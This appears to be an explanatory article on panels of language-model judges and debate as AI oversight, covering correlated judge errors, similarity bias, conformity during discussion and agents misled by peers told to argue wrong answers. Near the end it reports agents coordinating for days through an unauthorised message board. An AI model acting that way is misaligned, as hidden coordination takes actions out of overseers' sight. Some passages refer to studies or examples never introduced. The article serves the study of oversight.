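Developers often use language models as *judges* to grade other models' answers, since people can't read them all. Any single judge has quirks, so developers may ask several and take the majority verdict. According to *Who judges the judges?* (2026), Verga and colleagues proposed such a panel in 2024. Its smaller models, from different families, matched human ratings better than one large judge did, at a seventh of the cost. Panels can also approve or block an agent's actions, or advise an agent that makes the final decision for its user.

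In all these uses, people tend to treat agreement among the models as a sign that the verdict is reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a two-to-one split as medium-confidence.

### Two models that argue before a judge

"Debate" is also the name of an oversight method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for AI systems whose work people cannot check themselves. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers rather than trying to agree, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The method rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The debaters' positions are assigned, so they are not evidence of the truth, and the result depends on the judge.

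Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 100 questions about little-known scientific and technical topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds. The judges included 507 people across five conditions, about half of whom started with a false general view of the topic. Reading a debate raised individual accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one assigned answer instead, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 after).

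Model judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 (a drop that could be due to chance), and three other commercial models showed no clear change. These judges already knew most of the answers, so the experiment is a weak test of a method meant for questions beyond the judge's ability.

### Four premises behind a panel

The case for trusting a panel's agreement needs four premises, the first two of them familiar from Condorcet's jury theorem:

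1. Each judge is right more often than chance.
2. The judges' errors are independent.
3. If the judges talk, they do not copy one another's errors.
4. The verdict a judge states is the one it would give in private.

Judges usually beat chance on average, but on some tasks they do so only slightly. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had models predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and compares the outcomes. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes, probably because they shared an impression of which version ought to win. Sixteen votes from one judge carried only as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

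The assumption that judges make independent errors fails much more widely. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families. In most of the tests, they judged how two sentences relate or which of two explanations fits a story, and in RewardBench they chose the better of two replies.

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted majority if errors were independent |
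|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (replies) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right on only 63.1 per cent of items. The answer key came from the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' errors are debatable.

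Comparing a panel with its best member is slightly unfair, because finding the best member requires an answer key. A panel protects users who might otherwise pick a bad judge, but it offers less to those who can test the judges first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median grade of three model judges never beat the most accurate single judge, and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. On 84 items where a separate decision model was confidently wrong, the median matched that model's wrong answer on 73 of them.

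### Judges that share the mistakes they grade

A judge can also share mistakes with the model it is grading. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA). If two models give option $o$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$, their observed agreement over a set of questions $D$ is the average chance that they choose the same option:

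$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Because accurate models often agree simply by being right, CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same average probabilities of a right answer, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$. If every question has $n$ options, the formulas are

$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

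Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 ten-option questions correctly, with full confidence in every answer. Both are right on 74 questions and both are wrong on 14, choosing the same wrong option on eight of those. Then $c_{obs}$ is 0.82, $c_{exp}$ is 0.644 and $\kappa_p$ is 0.49. If they had never chosen the same wrong option, $\kappa_p$ would be 0.27. An older measure, error consistency, is about 0.63 in both cases because it does not depend on which wrong answers the models chose.

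Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple choice (51 per cent against 41).

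Accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges, which explains part of the correlation. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. But even without favouritism, a judge that has no answer key must rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept mistakes it would make itself. This explanation is more worrying for oversight, because the judge is least able to catch the mistakes it shares. The study establishes a correlation, but showing causation would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

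The same researchers sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and they warned that juries of models could lose their independence.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found correlated errors in three models from 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two replies in 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than a single model.

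Adding weaker judges made the panel's errors more independent. When five small open models joined six frontier ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. That was below the score of the three frontier models. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, however, the mixed panel scored highest, at 71.3 per cent. The majority vote of the three frontier models scored 68.0 per cent, lower than their average individual score of 71.

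### When judges discuss

Carro and colleagues also had panels of models judge the debates. Each judge's prompt gave it either the true or the false general view of the topic, and one view always had one more judge than the other. The false view had the majority in half of the panels, so the design itself led to overall accuracy near 50 per cent. The comparisons between procedures are therefore more useful than the accuracy scores.

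Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 53.8 per cent accuracy when they voted after debating, and 55.3 per cent when their votes were weighted by stated confidence. They reached 50.0 per cent when they discussed without having to agree, and 44.0 per cent when they had to reach consensus. A majority vote taken before the consensus discussion would have been right 49.0 per cent of the time. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

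During discussion, judges in the minority changed their verdicts 25.1 per cent of the time and judges in the majority 8.2 per cent. When the panel had to reach consensus, the rates were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. The consensus rule added no evidence about the question, so judges probably made many of the extra switches just to reach agreement. They did not vote again in private, so we can't tell how many had been persuaded. The recovery in PHANTOM-BENCH once agents saw one another's private decisions also suggests that verdicts given after discussion don't reliably reflect what judges would decide alone.

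Higher confidence did not stop correct judges from switching to wrong answers. In the three-judge panels, minority judges with the true view gave up a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time, while those with the false view adopted the right answer 17.7 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive, or that the judges held more firmly to the false view they had been given. Among judges of equal confidence, the difference was not statistically clear.

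In seven-judge panels that mixed five models with different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while in panels of copies of one model it lowered accuracy from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. Minority judges in the mixed panels also moved towards the right answer more often than away from it. But the mixed panels were already more accurate before the debate (61.3 per cent against 50.5), so some of their models may have been less likely to follow the false view in their prompts.

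Discussion can also spread biases that judges already have. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that debate among judges amplified their biases in the first round, with little sign of recovery in later rounds. Okawa's groups of judges likewise reached a biased consensus within a round or two.

*The Formalism Trap* (2026) argues that a group's apparent consensus can mislead even a model outside the group that judges its work. One way to check for this is to show the judge the same answer with and without the other agents' messages, as *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) does, and see whether the rating changes.

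### One agent with five advisers

When an agent consults other agents and then answers for its user, the user may never see how much the others disagreed. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a *representative agent* that received the answers and reasons of five peers, some of which were told to argue for a particular wrong answer. The study used six models as representatives, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, and asked them questions about academic knowledge, social bias and the choice of software tools.

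With five honest peers, the representative was about as accurate as it was alone, or slightly more so. Most models' accuracy held up against one or two wrong peers but collapsed once three of the five were wrong. With all five wrong, Gemma3-12B scored below 10 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from the first wrong peer onwards. A reasoning model in the same role was similarly vulnerable.

Ko and colleagues then varied what the wrong peers were like:

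- *Apparent expertise.* The prompt did not name the peers' models, but wrong peers running on more capable models did more damage. Three Qwen2.5-14B peers misled a Qwen2.5-7B representative more than three copies of itself did. On several tasks, they also did more harm to Qwen representatives than GPT-4o peers did, perhaps because models of one family find similar arguments plausible.
- *Length.* A single wrong peer did more harm with three paragraphs than with one sentence. On questions about social bias, this cost Qwen2.5-7B three to four points. Qwen2.5-14B lost about ten points when the text contained enough information to answer, and almost nothing when it did not.
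- *Style.* Appeals to credibility or logic lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Rhetoric did no extra harm to Qwen2.5-7B and sometimes helped it slightly.

The representatives may have been acting rationally, since their prompt told them to integrate the opinions they received and an independent majority is usually worth following. The length test does not isolate the effect of length, because longer arguments may also contain better points. The peers that gave wrong answers were following instructions, so the results are better evidence of vulnerability to deliberate deception than to ordinary error.

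### Whether overseers should talk before they vote

Designers can keep overseers separate only if they control every channel between them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated for several days through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to join.

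The best reason to let overseers talk is that they may hold different evidence, as the four village leaders did. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) proves a theorem about juries in which each juror holds part of the evidence and the losing side discloses what it has after each vote. This may flip the verdict, and the other side may then flip it back with its own evidence. In a large jury, the process very probably ends after at most two rounds. The theorem supports discussion among reviewers who have read different files or logs, but judges who have all read the same transcript have little to disclose.

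*Reasoning Jury* (2026) had panels of models look for faulty steps in a piece of reasoning, and compared moderated discussion with simply pooling every juror's objections. Pooling found more of the faults than discussion did in a panel of frontier models, and slightly more in panels of weaker models, but discussion among the weaker models raised fewer false alarms. The choice therefore depends on whether missed faults or false alarms are worse. A panel meant to stop dangerous actions could skip discussion and block any action that a reviewer objects to.

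Discussion did not improve the accuracy of the human judges in the Carro study, which was 63.0 per cent after they read the debate and 62.2 per cent after they discussed it. The accuracy of majority votes without discussion rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it, although the researchers calculated these votes afterwards from the same participants' answers.

Recording first votes is as useful for judges as for debating agents, and here it would have shown that the consensus panels were more accurate before they talked. Judges may cling to a recorded verdict, but only if they can see it. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulated a jury in which each juror's prompt assigned it a starting vote. When the experimenters removed those votes, one of three groups of Llama-4-Scout jurors reached a unanimous verdict, the only group to do so in 18 runs. GPT-4o jurors hardly ever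 changed their votes under either condition. Three runs are very little evidence, and the jurors had not chosen their assigned votes. To keep judges from clinging to their first verdicts, a system could hide the record from them, let them exchange evidence and then hold a second secret ballot.

Judges can share errors even in their first verdicts, so a unanimous first ballot may still need an outside check. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a panel's approvals against source documents when the risk of shared error is high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends testing the panel on about 100 examples with trusted answers. In its ten-judge panel, removing one cluster of judges with similar errors would have corrected 104 of 319 wrong majorities on RewardBench. Using the trusted examples to choose a better voting rule was harder. On eight sets of factual claims, the automatic selector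 always picked a plain majority vote, so the examples were more useful for measuring how far to trust the panel than for improving its verdicts.
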